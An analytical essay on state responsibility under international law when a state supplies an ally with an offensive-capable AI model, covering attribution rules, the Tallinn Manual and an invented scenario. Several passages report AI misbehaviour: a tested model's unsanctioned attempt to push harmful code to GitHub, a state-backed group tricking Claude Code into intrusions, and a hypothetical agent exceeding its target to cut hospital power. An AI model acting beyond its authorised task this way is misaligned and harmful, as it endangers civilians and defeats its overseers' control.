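# State Responsibility for Cyber Operations That Allies Carry Out with Supplied AI Models

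## The rules of state responsibility and the ways an AI model reaches an ally

State responsibility is the part of international law that covers when a state is responsible for breaking its obligations to other states and what it then owes them. Governments apply the same rules to a cyber operation as to an artillery strike or the seizure of a ship. The rules are harder to apply when one state carries out the operation and another state, or a company on its territory, supplied the means. Arms transfers have long raised this problem. The means can now be an offensive-capable model, an AI model that can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems with little human help, and the ally that receives it may be at war.

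A lawyer advising the supplying state (the state that provides the model, or that authorises or directs a company to provide it) has to work out whose operation it was, whether it was unlawful and, if so, what the supplier is responsible for. The starting point is the concept of an internationally wrongful act.

### Attribution, breach and the three grounds of responsibility

A state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct can be an act or a failure to act. *State responsibility*, a reference page where NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) collects governments' statements of the law, adds a further step, which is to check whether a circumstance such as self-defence or necessity removes the wrongfulness.

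Attribution in this sense means that conduct legally counts as the state's own. That question can remain open even after investigators trace an intrusion to a particular building and a minister publicly names the culprit. Conduct can also be attributable to a state without anyone having announced it. According to Romania's 2021 statement, responsibility is an objective fact that exists whether or not the injured state invokes it.

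Whether a state has committed a breach depends on primary rules, which tell states what they must and must not do. The law of state responsibility consists of secondary rules, which govern the consequences of a violation. Japan's 2021 statement lists the most important primary rules for cyber operations as sovereignty, non-intervention, the prohibition of the use of force and the law of armed conflict. As Russia noted in its 2021 statement, an act that domestic law permits can still be wrongful internationally. An export licence for a model therefore protects the company under domestic law but has no bearing on whether the supply was lawful between states.

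A state can answer for a harmful cyber operation on three grounds, and each requires different proof.

The most direct basis for holding a state responsible is that the operation was its own. Austria's 2024 statement lists those whose conduct counts as the state's: its organs, bodies that exercise governmental authority, organs that another state has placed at its disposal, and private actors who work on its instructions or under its direction or effective control. A state is also responsible for conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts, and for the acts of officials who exceed their orders.

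A state may instead have helped with another state's wrongful act. The operation is then attributed to the ally, and the supplying state is responsible for its aid or assistance if it had the necessary knowledge and the act would also have been wrongful if the supplying state had committed it. If the ally's operation was lawful, the supplying state is not responsible on this ground.

The remaining ground is failure to prevent harm, which falls under due diligence. According to Norway's 2021 statement, a state may be responsible if it knows that an operation from its territory is causing serious adverse consequences for another state's rights and fails to take reasonably available measures to end the operation. The operator can be a criminal gang or a foreign army. The claimant need not attribute the operation to the state where the servers are located, because that state is responsible for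 its own inaction.

One set of facts can engage all three grounds, and they are easy to confuse. Even if the ally gave the order, the supplier may still be responsible for assisting the attack or for failing to exercise due diligence. The location of the servers does not make the ally's attack an attack by the host state (the state where the developer or the servers are).

### The ILC Articles and the Tallinn Manual

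Most of these rules appear in the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts. The International Law Commission (ILC), a United Nations body of legal experts that codifies and develops international law, completed the 59 articles in 2001. They are divided into four parts. Part One covers the wrongful act itself, with chapters on general principles, attribution (Articles 4 to 11), breach, responsibility for another state's act (Articles 16 to 19) and the circumstances that preclude wrongfulness. Under Part Two, which covers consequences, the responsible state must stop a continuing wrong, offer assurances against repetition where circumstances require them, and make full reparation. Part Three covers how an injured state brings a claim and when it may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts aimed at making the wrongdoer comply. Part Four contains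 general provisions.

The Articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly took note of them in Resolution 56/83 and commended them to governments, but left open whether states would adopt them in binding form. Their legal force comes from customary law, the unwritten law that states create through consistent practice they regard as obligatory. The International Court of Justice has applied several of the Articles as custom, but governments are somewhat more guarded about the Articles as a whole. Australia said in 2020 that "much of" the customary law is reflected in them, Poland referred to a large part, and Brazil said in 2021 that the status of some provisions remains unclear and that states disagree about them in the General Assembly. A careful legal opinion therefore relies on the particular article and the evidence that it is custom. That evidence is strong for the attribution rules,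 and in 2024 the African Union endorsed the ILC's attribution rules for cyberspace on behalf of its members, subject to any specific rules that may emerge.

No special regime displaces these rules online, as Finland concluded in 2020. But in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, Khotcholava (2026) counted only 37 states with published positions on how international law applies in cyberspace, fewer than one in five UN members.

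The Tallinn Manual fills some of the gap. According to CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual* page, nineteen international lawyers wrote the second edition, published in 2017, under the direction of Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College and the University of Exeter. The first edition, published in 2013, covered the most serious cyber operations, those that amount to a use of force or occur in war. The second added everyday incidents below that level and treats state responsibility at length. The Manual is not legally binding, and it represents the views of the lawyers who wrote it, not those of NATO, CCDCOE or any government.

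The Tallinn Manual is also less uniform than a citation to it suggests. *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026), Rain Liivoja's post for the Lieber Institute, the law of war centre at West Point, reviews the experts' disagreement about when a cyber operation is an "attack" under the law of armed conflict. All of them accepted that it is one if it can reasonably be expected to cause injury, death or physical damage, and that became Rule 92. A majority thought that having to replace physical components counts as damage. Only a minority thought that disabling a system was enough in itself. A lawyer who relies on the Manual should check whether a proposition comes from a rule that the whole group accepted or from a view in the commentary that only some of the experts held.

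The third edition of the Tallinn Manual is overdue or nearly so. The CCDCOE launched it in 2021 as a five-year project, again under Schmitt, and opened an online tool where experts could propose changes in light of states' newer statements. Like the earlier editions, it will be a non-binding scholarly work. It had not appeared by early December 2026, and the Lieber Institute's discussion of that year's conference in Tallinn still used the second edition.

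None of these texts mentions AI models, and some lawyers doubt that they can be applied to them. Scholars discussed this question at a November 2025 workshop, which Klaudia Klonowska describes in the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026). Some participants held that AI changes cyber operations in degree but not in kind, because the range of possible effects stays the same. Others expected the number and speed of operations to exceed what states can defend against, and wanted to keep the legal conclusions open to revision. The overall conclusion was that AI makes no qualitative difference that would defeat the existing law. That seems right for state responsibility, because its rules concern who acted and what they breached, whatever tool they used, so the difficulty lies in the facts.

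### What the models can do and who may use them

The best public evidence of capability comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with no human help. Unlike earlier simulations, this one had no weak route planted by the testers, so the models had to find their own way in.

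Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs of the test, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed 42.6 hours and $429, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Until April, no model had completed even AISI's much easier network, which was small and weakly defended.

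The conditions favoured the models in some ways. AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a configuration error gave the models more internal access at the start than the testers had intended. The test is therefore not evidence that a model can stay hidden or do lasting damage on a live network, and it did not involve power grids or military systems. However, AISI regards the result as the minimum these models can do, and a supplier equipping an ally's cyber command might well lift the same safeguards.

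For a lawyer, the price matters as much as the success rate. When an attempt costs $168, a lack of money or skilled staff holds an ally back much less than it used to. Permission to use the model becomes the scarce thing, which makes granting it a consequential decision. The model's degree of autonomy matters too. Under its safety framework, OpenAI rates a model "Critical", the top tier for cybersecurity, if it can devise and execute a novel attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal alone, among other possible grounds. AISI's findings support that rating for both Astra models. A commander who gives such a model a goal may not know in advance which systems the model will touch on the way, and the supplier will usually know less than the commander.

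The developers themselves limit who can use this capability. Anthropic first released its Mythos Preview model only to chosen organisations, and in June 2026 it extended the programme to organisations in more than 15 countries. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported an expansion to more than 200 companies and governments, after organisations had lobbied for a place for two months. The public received Fable 5, a model of the same class with protections that divert some high-risk cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. OpenAI has a similar two-tier system, in which it vets security researchers and organisations. It gave those it approved a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails so that they could hunt for bugs, study malware and reverse engineer attacks. By November 2026 its trusted-access programme, Daybreak, covered a more permissive version of GPT-6.2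 Astra, still with monitoring, according to Thesis9. A government can restrict access further, as an order of June 2026 did for foreign access.

The companies present these schemes as help for defenders. But defenders use largely the same skills as attackers, and a flaw that a participant finds in its own software often exists in its enemy's software too.

As of early December 2026, no state had been publicly confirmed to have given an ally at war an offensive-capable model for use in attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it took to be Chinese and state-sponsored had tricked its coding agent, Claude Code, into attacking technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group misused a commercial service against the provider's wishes, but the case shows that a state-backed attacker can run operations through a model on someone else's servers, which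 is the central technical issue.

### Four ways of supply

A supplier's legal position depends heavily on how the model reaches the ally, because the method determines who operates the model, what the supplier learns about its use and whether the supplier can stop that use.

In a weights transfer, the supplier gives the ally the model's parameter files, and the ally runs the model on its own machines. The supplier then cannot see how the model is used unless the ally tells it, and cannot switch the model off. The ally can remove the safeguards, and copies can spread to others. Legal analysis therefore focuses on the transfer and on what the supplier knew or expected at the time. An ally can also download an open-weight model, whose files are public, without asking any government. AISI's 2025 evaluations put such models 6 to 10 months behind the frontier. AISI has since found a smaller gap,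 but cautions that this does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in cyber ability.

Under hosted access, the model stays on the servers of the developer or a cloud company. The ally sends instructions over a network and receives results or, where the model acts as an agent, has it carry out the steps itself. The provider can log the ally's use, set limits by task or target, and close the account. Supply is therefore a continuing service, which the supplier in effect renews each day it leaves the connection open. Logs that help a provider catch misuse may later be evidence of what it knew. How much it knew is uncertain, since the provider may be unable to tell from a log of commands sent to an IP address that the address belongs to a hospital, and a military customer may insist on keeping its traffic private.

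Some customers need embedded engineers, developer staff who work inside a government agency to adapt and maintain the model, as Anthropic engineers have done at the US National Security Agency. Klonowska, in the Lieber Institute post on the November 2025 workshop, calls them forward-deployed engineers and writes that a commander may turn to them for information about the model's performance, unexpected behaviour and possible breaches. An engineer in that position may learn of a planned operation before the supplying government does, and may make the change to the model that allows the operation to go ahead. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they directly participate in hostilities, and the workshop participants disagreed about when this would apply to an engineer. Some thought it would apply only during the act of modifying or updating the system, while others would extend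 it to the whole time the engineer is available to do so. The answer does not settle whether the engineer's conduct is attributable to a state.

Finally, the supplying state can keep the model and run the operation itself at the ally's request. The ally names an objective, and the supplying state's personnel direct the model to achieve it. This form of help leaves the supplying state the most exposed in law, because those personnel are its own organs and the operation is, on its face, its own act. It can still look like the most politically discreet form of help, since no technology changes hands.

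Real arrangements will mix these methods. Hosted access with a few engineers on site is a likely combination, because the model needs adapting to the networks it will attack and few developers would willingly hand over the weights.

### The invented example

The following example is invented, and its facts stay the same throughout. An ally is defending itself against invasion. A company in the supplying state gives the ally's cyber command hosted access to a model with offensive capabilities and embeds four engineers there. The supplying state is also the host state because the company is located in it. Days are counted from the start of access.

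| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 | The ally uses the model to disable the logistics system of the enemy's air defences. |
| 18 | An agent running on the model goes beyond its assigned target and cuts power to 200,000 people and two hospitals for nine hours. |
| 20 | The company reports the Day 18 incident to its government, the supplying state. |
| 33 | The ally deliberately repeats the power cut. |
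| 40 | Malware from another of the ally's operations spreads to 4,000 modems in an uninvolved state and costs 12 million euros. |
| 45 | Access ends. |

The timing also matters. The supplying state's government had the company's report for 13 days before the ally cut the power on purpose, and access stayed open for another 12 days afterward.

Day 18 has a recent parallel, though it may look like the least plausible entry. During a 2026 cyber evaluation in which the model had internet access and the provider's cyber safeguards were off, the model's unsanctioned activity reached GitHub, a real platform for software developers. AISI wrote that it had not previously seen risks around autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. It had found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, but an ally's cyber command would probably also want internet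 access on and the safeguards off.

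## Deciding which state an AI-enabled operation belongs to

To attribute an operation, a lawyer asks how the people who ran it were related to the state. The ILC Articles list the relationships that count, from an official in post to a private person whose act the state later adopts. Trying them roughly in that order saves work, because the closest relationships need the least proof. The Tallinn Manual condenses the list into three rules. Rule 15 covers a state's organs and the bodies that exercise its authority, Rule 16 covers organs that one state lends to another, and Rule 17 covers private persons whom a state instructs or controls, or whose conduct it adopts.

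The same conduct can be attributed to more than one state, so a finding against the ally does not clear the supplier. Conduct that fits none of the grounds on the list is not attributed to a state unless states have agreed on a special rule, though the state may still be responsible for failing to prevent it.

### State organs and bodies with governmental authority

Under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), whatever a state organ does in its official capacity is an act of the state. The commentary interprets "organ" broadly, to include every branch and level of government and junior as well as senior officials. Any body that domestic law classifies as an organ counts as one, and a state cannot avoid responsibility by denying that status to a body that in fact acts as an organ.

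Operations by military cyber commands and intelligence agencies are easy to attribute to a state. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by Chinese and European lawyers, gives US Cyber Command, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's GCHQ as examples. An operation by an ally's cyber command is therefore attributable to the ally, and a claimant does not have to show who gave the order or whether ministers knew.

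Article 5 extends the rule to bodies outside the state's structure that domestic law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private security firm that runs a prison, but only while they use that authority. The Commission's example is a railway company with police powers, whose policing is an act of the state but whose ticket sales are not. Selling access to a model is likewise a commercial activity, even when the buyer is an army. Chen and colleagues read the category somewhat more broadly than the Commission, since they would accept a contract as the source of authority and mention firms that governments hire for national cyber defence. The Commission calls the category narrow and requires a law that specifically authorises the conduct as an exercise of public authority. A statute that licensed a company to break into foreign networks on the government's behalf would probably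 meet that test, but an ordinary supply contract probably would not.

### Personnel on loan to an ally

A supplying state may send its own cyber specialists with the model. Article 6 transfers responsibility for their conduct to the ally only if they are organs of the sending state, exercise the ally's governmental authority with its consent and for its purposes, and are under the ally's exclusive direction and control.

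The cases apply this test strictly. When a British consul in Persia took temporary charge of the French consulate and lost some papers, an arbitrator held in 1931 that Britain was not responsible for his negligence, because he had been acting for France. Swiss police who handled customs and immigration in Liechtenstein, with Liechtenstein's agreement, remained Switzerland's responsibility because they applied Swiss law and exercised Swiss authority. The Commission likewise holds a state responsible for troops it sends to help defend another country if they stay under its command. So if a cyber team takes its targets from the ally but its orders from home, its operations belong to the state that sent it. If the two states give the orders jointly, the operations belong to both.

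Article 6 does not cover a company's staff, because they were never organs of the sending state. The Commission makes the same point about most experts whom governments lend under technical assistance programmes.

### Orders exceeded by an officer or an agent

Under Article 7, a state remains responsible when its organs exceed their authority or disobey instructions, provided they act in an official capacity. The leading case concerns two Mexican officers who failed to extort money from a French national named Caire, took him to their barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used means it gave them. Chen and colleagues give the equivalent cyber example of an officer who uses official infrastructure to disable another country's power grid without permission. If the same officer hacked a bank for private gain, the theft would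 not count as the state's act.

An AI agent that a military unit runs can exceed its orders too, and there are two ways to attribute the resulting operation to the state. One is to treat the agent like a disobedient officer and apply Article 7. But the agent is neither an organ nor a person, and Boutin, a legal scholar at the Asser Institute in The Hague, warns that this kind of reasoning lends support to the idea of legal personality for machines. The simpler way is to look at the unit. Its members chose the agent, gave it a goal and connected it to a network, which is all conduct of an organ under Article 4, and the agent's actions resulted from that conduct. On either approach, the government cannot defend itself by showing that the agent's instructions ruled out the target it hit.

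The AISI test of July 2026, in which a model's activity reached GitHub, shows that the rule depends little on anyone's intentions. The model tried to get harmful code into a real software project outside the exercise, without anyone at the institute asking it to. The institute reported that no harm resulted, so the episode may never lead to a claim between states. But the institute is a government body and was doing its official work, so the United Kingdom could hardly have argued that the model's activity had nothing to do with the state.

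### Private persons and the effective control test

Article 8 applies when the people who carried out an operation have no official status. Their conduct belongs to the state if they were in fact acting on its instructions or under its direction or control at the time. Any one of the three is enough. Instructions are the simplest to recognise, because the state has ordered or requested the act. Direction suggests a continuing relationship in which the state leads without spelling out each step. Most of the argument has been about control, and two judgments of the International Court of Justice settled how much control a claimant has to prove.

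In the 1980s the United States backed the contras, an armed movement fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua sued, arguing that the contras were mercenaries with no real autonomy, so their killings, kidnappings and torture were American acts. The International Court of Justice rejected that argument in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). It held that even a "preponderant or decisive" American part in financing, organising, training and equipping the contras, selecting their targets and planning their operations would not make the abuses American acts, because the contras could well have committed them without American control. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the particular operations in which the abuses took place.

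The Court reached a different result where the United States had been more directly involved. In early 1984, people paid by a US agency laid mines in Nicaraguan ports on the agency's instructions and under its agents' supervision, and the Court held the United States responsible for the mining. It also held that arming and training the contras was itself a use of force, which is a separate issue from whether the contras' acts were attributable to the United States.

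In 1983 the CIA gave the contras a manual on psychological warfare that advised them to "neutralize" selected judges and officials and to hire professional criminals for certain jobs. According to press reports, a low-level contract employee wrote it, and a congressional committee found that most CIA officials learned of it from the news. The International Court of Justice nevertheless treated the manual as supplied by a US government agency. It held the United States responsible for issuing the manual, and so for encouraging unlawful acts, but the acts themselves remained the contras'. A supplier that fine-tunes a model for a particular kind of attack could similarly be responsible for supplying the model, while the attack is attributed to someone else.

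The second judgment, the International Court of Justice's *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), concerned the massacre at Srebrenica in July 1995. Bosnia argued that the killings were Serbia's act because Belgrade had paid and equipped the Bosnian Serb army. The Court first asked whether that army was so completely dependent on Belgrade that it amounted to an organ of the state. It found that the army was not, because the Bosnian Serb leaders had kept some real independence and at times disagreed with Belgrade over strategy. The Court then asked whether Belgrade had instructed or effectively controlled the killings themselves, and found no proof that it had. Álvarez Ortega (2015) traces both questions back to *Nicaragua*, where the stricter one was about agency and the other about effective control. If a group is completely dependent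 on a state, everything it does counts as the state's conduct, whereas effective control makes the state responsible only for the operation in question.

The Court still ruled against Serbia in part, holding that it had violated its duty to prevent the genocide of more than 7,000 people (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007, *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention*).

Bosnia had asked the Court to use a looser standard from the Tadić case. In 1999 the appeals chamber of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal held that a state need only have "overall control" of an organised armed group, which means financing and equipping the group and helping to plan and supervise its military operations. The Court refused, for reasons that still hold. The tribunal was trying an individual, and it needed the test to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international, which determined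 the rules that applied to him. A state can be involved enough to make a war international without being responsible for everything its side does. The Court also thought that the overall control test would stretch responsibility too far beyond a state's own conduct. The International Law Commission had already distinguished Tadić from the Court's earlier Nicaragua case on similar grounds in 2001.

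Some scholars want to revive the overall control test for cyber operations, because governments can work through hackers while staying just below the stricter threshold of effective control. The 2025 commentary of the International Committee of the Red Cross supports overall control for organised armed groups. But the Netherlands, Brazil, Norway and Ireland have endorsed effective control in their statements on cyberspace, and Chen and colleagues conclude that it is too early to say the law has changed. They add that many hacker groups are too loosely organised to meet the requirements of overall control anyway. A government lawyer should apply effective control and note overall control as an alternative, which might matter if an ally passed the model on to an organised militia.

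### Embedded engineers

It is not publicly known whether any of the Anthropic engineers at the NSA has taken part in a live operation, who assigns their work, or whether they can see the targets. Those facts would decide the status of an individual engineer's conduct, but they matter less for the agency's operations, because an intrusion run by NSA officers is an American act regardless of who maintained the software.

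The engineers' own status matters when the alleged wrong is something they did themselves, for example if one of them personally carried out the operation. There would then be two arguments for attributing the act to the United States. The first is that an engineer who did what an officer asked was acting on the state's instructions under Article 8. The second is that the whole team might count as a state organ. Chen and colleagues describe a case in which a state puts a private security company and government institutions into one team to handle a cyber emergency and keeps full authority over it. They think such a team could be a state organ even if domestic law doesn't recognize it as one.

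When a company's engineers work at the NSA, only one state is involved. When they are sent to a foreign ally's cyber command, two are, and the engineers' nationality and employer do not settle which state is responsible. If the ally's officers tell them what to do, their work is the ally's conduct. If their home government uses them to steer an operation, their work is the home government's conduct. If both happen, it may be the conduct of both states. The company's contract with the ally may show who assigns the engineers' tasks, but evidence of what happened in practice will count for more, because the test in Article 8 is whether people were "in fact" acting for the state.

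### Volunteers and conduct that a state adopts

On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced an "IT army" and pointed volunteers to a Telegram channel that listed Russian targets. People joined from many countries, and most of their attacks flooded websites with traffic until they failed. The volunteers were not organs of Ukraine, so attributing their attacks to Ukraine would most likely depend on Article 8.

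The answer probably varies from one attack to the next. A general appeal to join the fight is encouragement, which does not make the resulting attacks the state's. A post on a government channel that names a particular bank as the day's target is much closer to an instruction, which can be phrased as a request and need not be detailed. If a volunteer chose the target alone, the attack is the volunteer's own. The public record does not make clear how closely the ministry has run the channel since the first days, so it would be rash to attribute all of the IT Army's operations to Ukraine or to rule out attribution altogether.

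AI agents would make this harder to decide. A volunteer could give an agent the list and leave it unsupervised, and the agent might attack a hospital network that was not on the list. Where a state has only given instructions, the Commission asks whether the extra conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. An attack on an unlisted hospital seems clearly to go beyond it, so Ukraine could fairly argue that the attack was not its act.

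Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for private conduct afterwards if it acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own. The standard example is the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, which began as the act of militants and became Iran's when the authorities approved the occupation and decided to maintain it. Praising an act or confirming that it took place is not enough. A minister who says that volunteers did well has not adopted their operation, but one who says "we did this" may have. A supplying state that boasts about its country's model has not adopted the attack either, though it would be wise not to say "we" when describing it.

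### Whether autonomous agents leave a gap

Many writers fear that nobody will be responsible when an autonomous system does harm that no human chose. Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* sets out this argument for states. The law of state responsibility attributes human acts and omissions to the state. An operator who formally supervises a fast and opaque system may have no real influence on what it does. In that case, the operator has arguably done nothing that would make the state responsible for the harm. Chen and colleagues also note that automation can obscure the human agency that state responsibility has traditionally required.

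Boutin replies that the relevant human conduct has moved up the chain of command. An air defence system in automatic mode may fire before its operator can assess the threat, but someone decided to deploy it and set the limits within which it fires. Those decisions helped to cause the harm, and the people who made them are organs of the state. She concludes that there is no responsibility gap for states. She has doubts only about hypothetical systems so independent that the link to any human decision becomes too weak.

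Two papers from October 2026 reach the same conclusion more directly. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) argues that autonomy changes nothing, because neither Article 4 nor Article 8 depends on whether a human or a machine performed the act. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) argues the same about a system that a military cyber command fields. The papers share most of their authors, so they should count as one opinion. That opinion goes a little too far, since a state acts only through people and a lawyer must still identify some human conduct. With the agents of late 2026, that conduct is not hard to find, because somebody gave the agent a goal, access to a network and permission to act. When that person serves in a cyber command, the reply to the gap argument succeeds.

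Three problems remain, and they are often mistaken for the gap itself. One is that a state can be responsible even if no official was at fault, while a commander's criminal liability depends on what the commander knew. Malik and colleagues point out that in the Blaškić case the Yugoslav tribunal's appeals chamber refused to treat awareness of any risk, however low, as enough for liability. A commander who knew only that an AI agent was capable of an act may therefore escape conviction when the agent commits it.

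Evidence is another difficulty. Attribution now depends on the decision to deploy, and the record of that decision is usually secret. No authorisation record for Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, has become public. The law of evidence governs how a claimant can prove its case without such a record.

Outsourcing exposes a remaining limit in the rules. Suppose an agent strays from a military target into a water utility. The intrusion is attributable to the state if its cyber command ran the agent, but if a private contractor ran it on the state's instructions, the state can argue that the intrusion clearly went beyond the mission. The Commission says that a state giving lawful instructions to people outside its organs does not generally assume the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. The argument fails if the state had effective control of the operation, even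 if its instructions were ignored. A government that wants deniability thus has some reason to let contractors run its agents, and more reason the less predictable the agents are.

New rules could accidentally widen that opening. Nayak and colleagues propose a treaty clause that would make states responsible for what their autonomous cyber systems do, except when a system had scored above a threshold for meaningful human control and the harm came from an action outside its programmed limits. Under the current Article 7, a state remains responsible when one of its organs exceeds its limits. The exception would seldom apply to attacks on civilian systems, because the threshold for wholly civilian targets is 0.98 out of 1 and even their hypothetical well-governed system scores 0.91. But the weights behind those figures are illustrative, and a state negotiating such a treaty would have a strong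 incentive to lower the threshold.

### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is to assume that the attacker comes from the country where the model was made. The Claude Code intrusions that Anthropic reported in 2025 were plainly not an American operation, although they used an American tool. A foreign model also does not rule out a state as the attacker, since states can use foreign open-weight models.

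Infrastructure is similarly misleading evidence. According to the Tallinn Manual, showing that an operation came from government servers is usually not enough to attribute it to that government. Hosted access makes this evidence even less reliable, because if an agent works directly from the provider's cloud, every customer's intrusions may appear to come from the provider's country.

Lawyers also apply the effective control test where it does not belong. Article 8 covers private actors, so a claimant who applies it to a state's own cyber command takes on the burden of proving control, which Article 4 does not require. The test also does not apply between a supplying state and an ally's armed forces, which are organs of another state. Article 17 covers a state that directs and controls another in committing a wrongful act. According to the United Nations commentary on that article, such a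 state is responsible for the act itself, whereas one that merely assists is responsible only to the extent of its help. Supplying a model, even an indispensable one, falls far short of directing and controlling an ally's operations.

Attributing an operation to a state does not determine whether it was lawful. A government can admit that an operation was its own and defend it as lawful, and a government at war may well prefer to do so.

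### The invented example under each form of supply

In the example, where the ally has hosted access to the model and engineers are on site, every operation on the list belongs to the ally. Only one of the four forms of supply would reverse that conclusion.

| Form of supply | Who runs the operation | Whose act it is | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights transfer | The ally's cyber command, on its own machines | The ally's | Officials of the supplying state help to run a particular operation |
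| Hosted access | The ally's cyber command, through the company's servers | The ally's | Company staff run the operation on the supplying state's instructions |
| Embedded engineers | The ally's cyber command, with company staff beside it | The ally's, usually including the engineers' own work | The supplying state instructs the engineers |
| Operation at the ally's request | The supplying state's personnel | The supplying state's | The ally has exclusive command of the personnel (ally alone), or both states give the orders (both) |

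The Day 10 attack on the air defence logistics system is attributable to the ally because its cyber command carried it out. The Day 18 power cut is also attributable to the ally because the command had deployed the agent for official purposes, even though the agent left its assigned target. The repetition on Day 33 is a clearer case because it was deliberate. The modem failures on Day 40 are attributable to the ally too, even though nobody meant the malware to reach an uninvolved state.

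The enemy's lawyers will probably focus on hosted access, arguing that the company could have stopped any of these operations by closing the account and that its government could have ordered it to. Chen and colleagues include the power to frustrate an operation's success in effective control, but they also require control over the specific operation from beginning to end. Being able to cut off the supply does not amount to choosing the target or running the attack. The supplying state's government learned of the first power cut on Day 20 and left access open. That does not make the second power cut its act, although it may make the government responsible on other grounds.

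Suppose that on Day 32 one of the engineers removed a setting that stopped the model from attacking power grids. If an officer of the ally had requested the change, it would be the ally's conduct. If the supplying state's defence ministry had requested it, removing the setting would be the supplying state's own act, but the power cut on Day 33 would still be the ally's. The supplying state would then face a claim over its help, and the facts would be much worse for it than if it had merely left the account open.

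Attribution is simpler when the ally receives the model's weights, because neither the company nor its government takes part in what happens after delivery. If the ally removes the safeguards, that is also the ally's act.

If the supplying state's own cyber personnel ran the model and the ally only named the objectives, all four operations, including the agent's overrun on Day 18, would instead belong to the supplying state under Article 4. The ally's request would not change this, because the personnel would still answer to their own commanders. If the company's employees ran the operations at the ally's request, with no instructions from their government, they would be private persons acting for the ally, and the operations would be the ally's under Article 8.

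## Deciding whether the ally's operation broke international law

A supplying state is complicit only if the act it helped with was wrongful, so its lawyer has to judge the ally's operation before judging the help. Britain relied on this point in April 1986, after American aircraft flew from British bases to bomb Libya. Libya called Britain partly responsible. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, answered that the raid was lawful self-defence against terrorist attacks on American targets, so Britain had not assisted anything wrongful. The International Law Commission's commentary records that a veto stopped a Security Council resolution on the raid, but the General Assembly condemned the raid as a violation of the UN Charter. A supplier that uses this defence depends on its ally's operation being lawful, and other governments may disagree that it was.

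The ally must satisfy two sets of rules. The UN Charter governs whether it may use force at all, and the law of armed conflict governs how it fights. An ally can comply with one and break the other.

### What self-defence excuses

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the use of force between states, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself against an armed attack. A state that stays within Article 51 does not breach the prohibition, so it needs no excuse for using force. But a cyber operation against an invader also enters the invader's networks and may disrupt trade that a treaty protects. War once suspended such treaties, but today they generally stay in force during a war.

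Under Article 21 of the ILC Articles, a lawful measure of self-defence under the UN Charter is not wrongful, even if it would otherwise breach obligations beyond the ban on force. Paddeu, in *Self-Defence as a Circumstance Precluding Wrongfulness*, explains why this rule is needed. When the International Court of Justice finds that force did not qualify as self-defence, it also finds a breach of territorial sovereignty and of the rule against intervention. This implies that lawful self-defence breaches neither. Article 51 of the Charter cannot explain why, because it is an exception only to the ban on force.

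Paddeu limits Article 21 to breaches that are a side effect of defensive force, but much cyber work involves no force. If the ally copies files from an enemy ministry, its lawyers could argue that the theft was part of the armed campaign, that it was a justified countermeasure, or that spying breaches no rule. The first argument is good when the files guide strikes. The lawyers could also argue for a broader reading of Article 21, since its wording does not mention force.

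Force used in self-defence must be necessary to resist the attack and proportionate to it. Article 21 does not excuse breaches of the law of armed conflict, which binds both sides equally, so a country fighting off an invasion has no more right to attack a hospital than the invader has. It also does not excuse breaches of the human rights that states may not suspend even in an emergency. Article 21 mainly governs relations between the defender and the attacker, and the Commission deliberately left open how self-defence affects third states.

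### When a cyber operation is an attack

Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines an attack as an act of violence against the enemy, whether in offence or defence. The rules on proportionality and most of those on precautions apply only to attacks. Even when an operation is not an attack, the military must direct it against military objectives and take constant care to spare civilians.

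Governments broadly accept the core of the Tallinn Manual's Rule 92, which treats cyber operations as attacks if they are reasonably expected to cause injury, death or physical damage. They disagree about operations that disable a system without damaging it. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, found 24 states whose published positions mentioned the notion of attack. Six leaned towards requiring physical harm, 12 took a wider view, and six had not committed themselves.

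States within each group differ on the details. Israel requires physical damage, so cutting the power to a military airfield is an attack only if the planners expect something like an aircraft crash to follow. France counts an operation as an attack if it stops a system from providing its service, even temporarily, and the enemy has to act to restore the service. Costa Rica counts ransomware that encrypts data reversibly. Germany also does not require physical damage, but it excludes intrusion and copying data.

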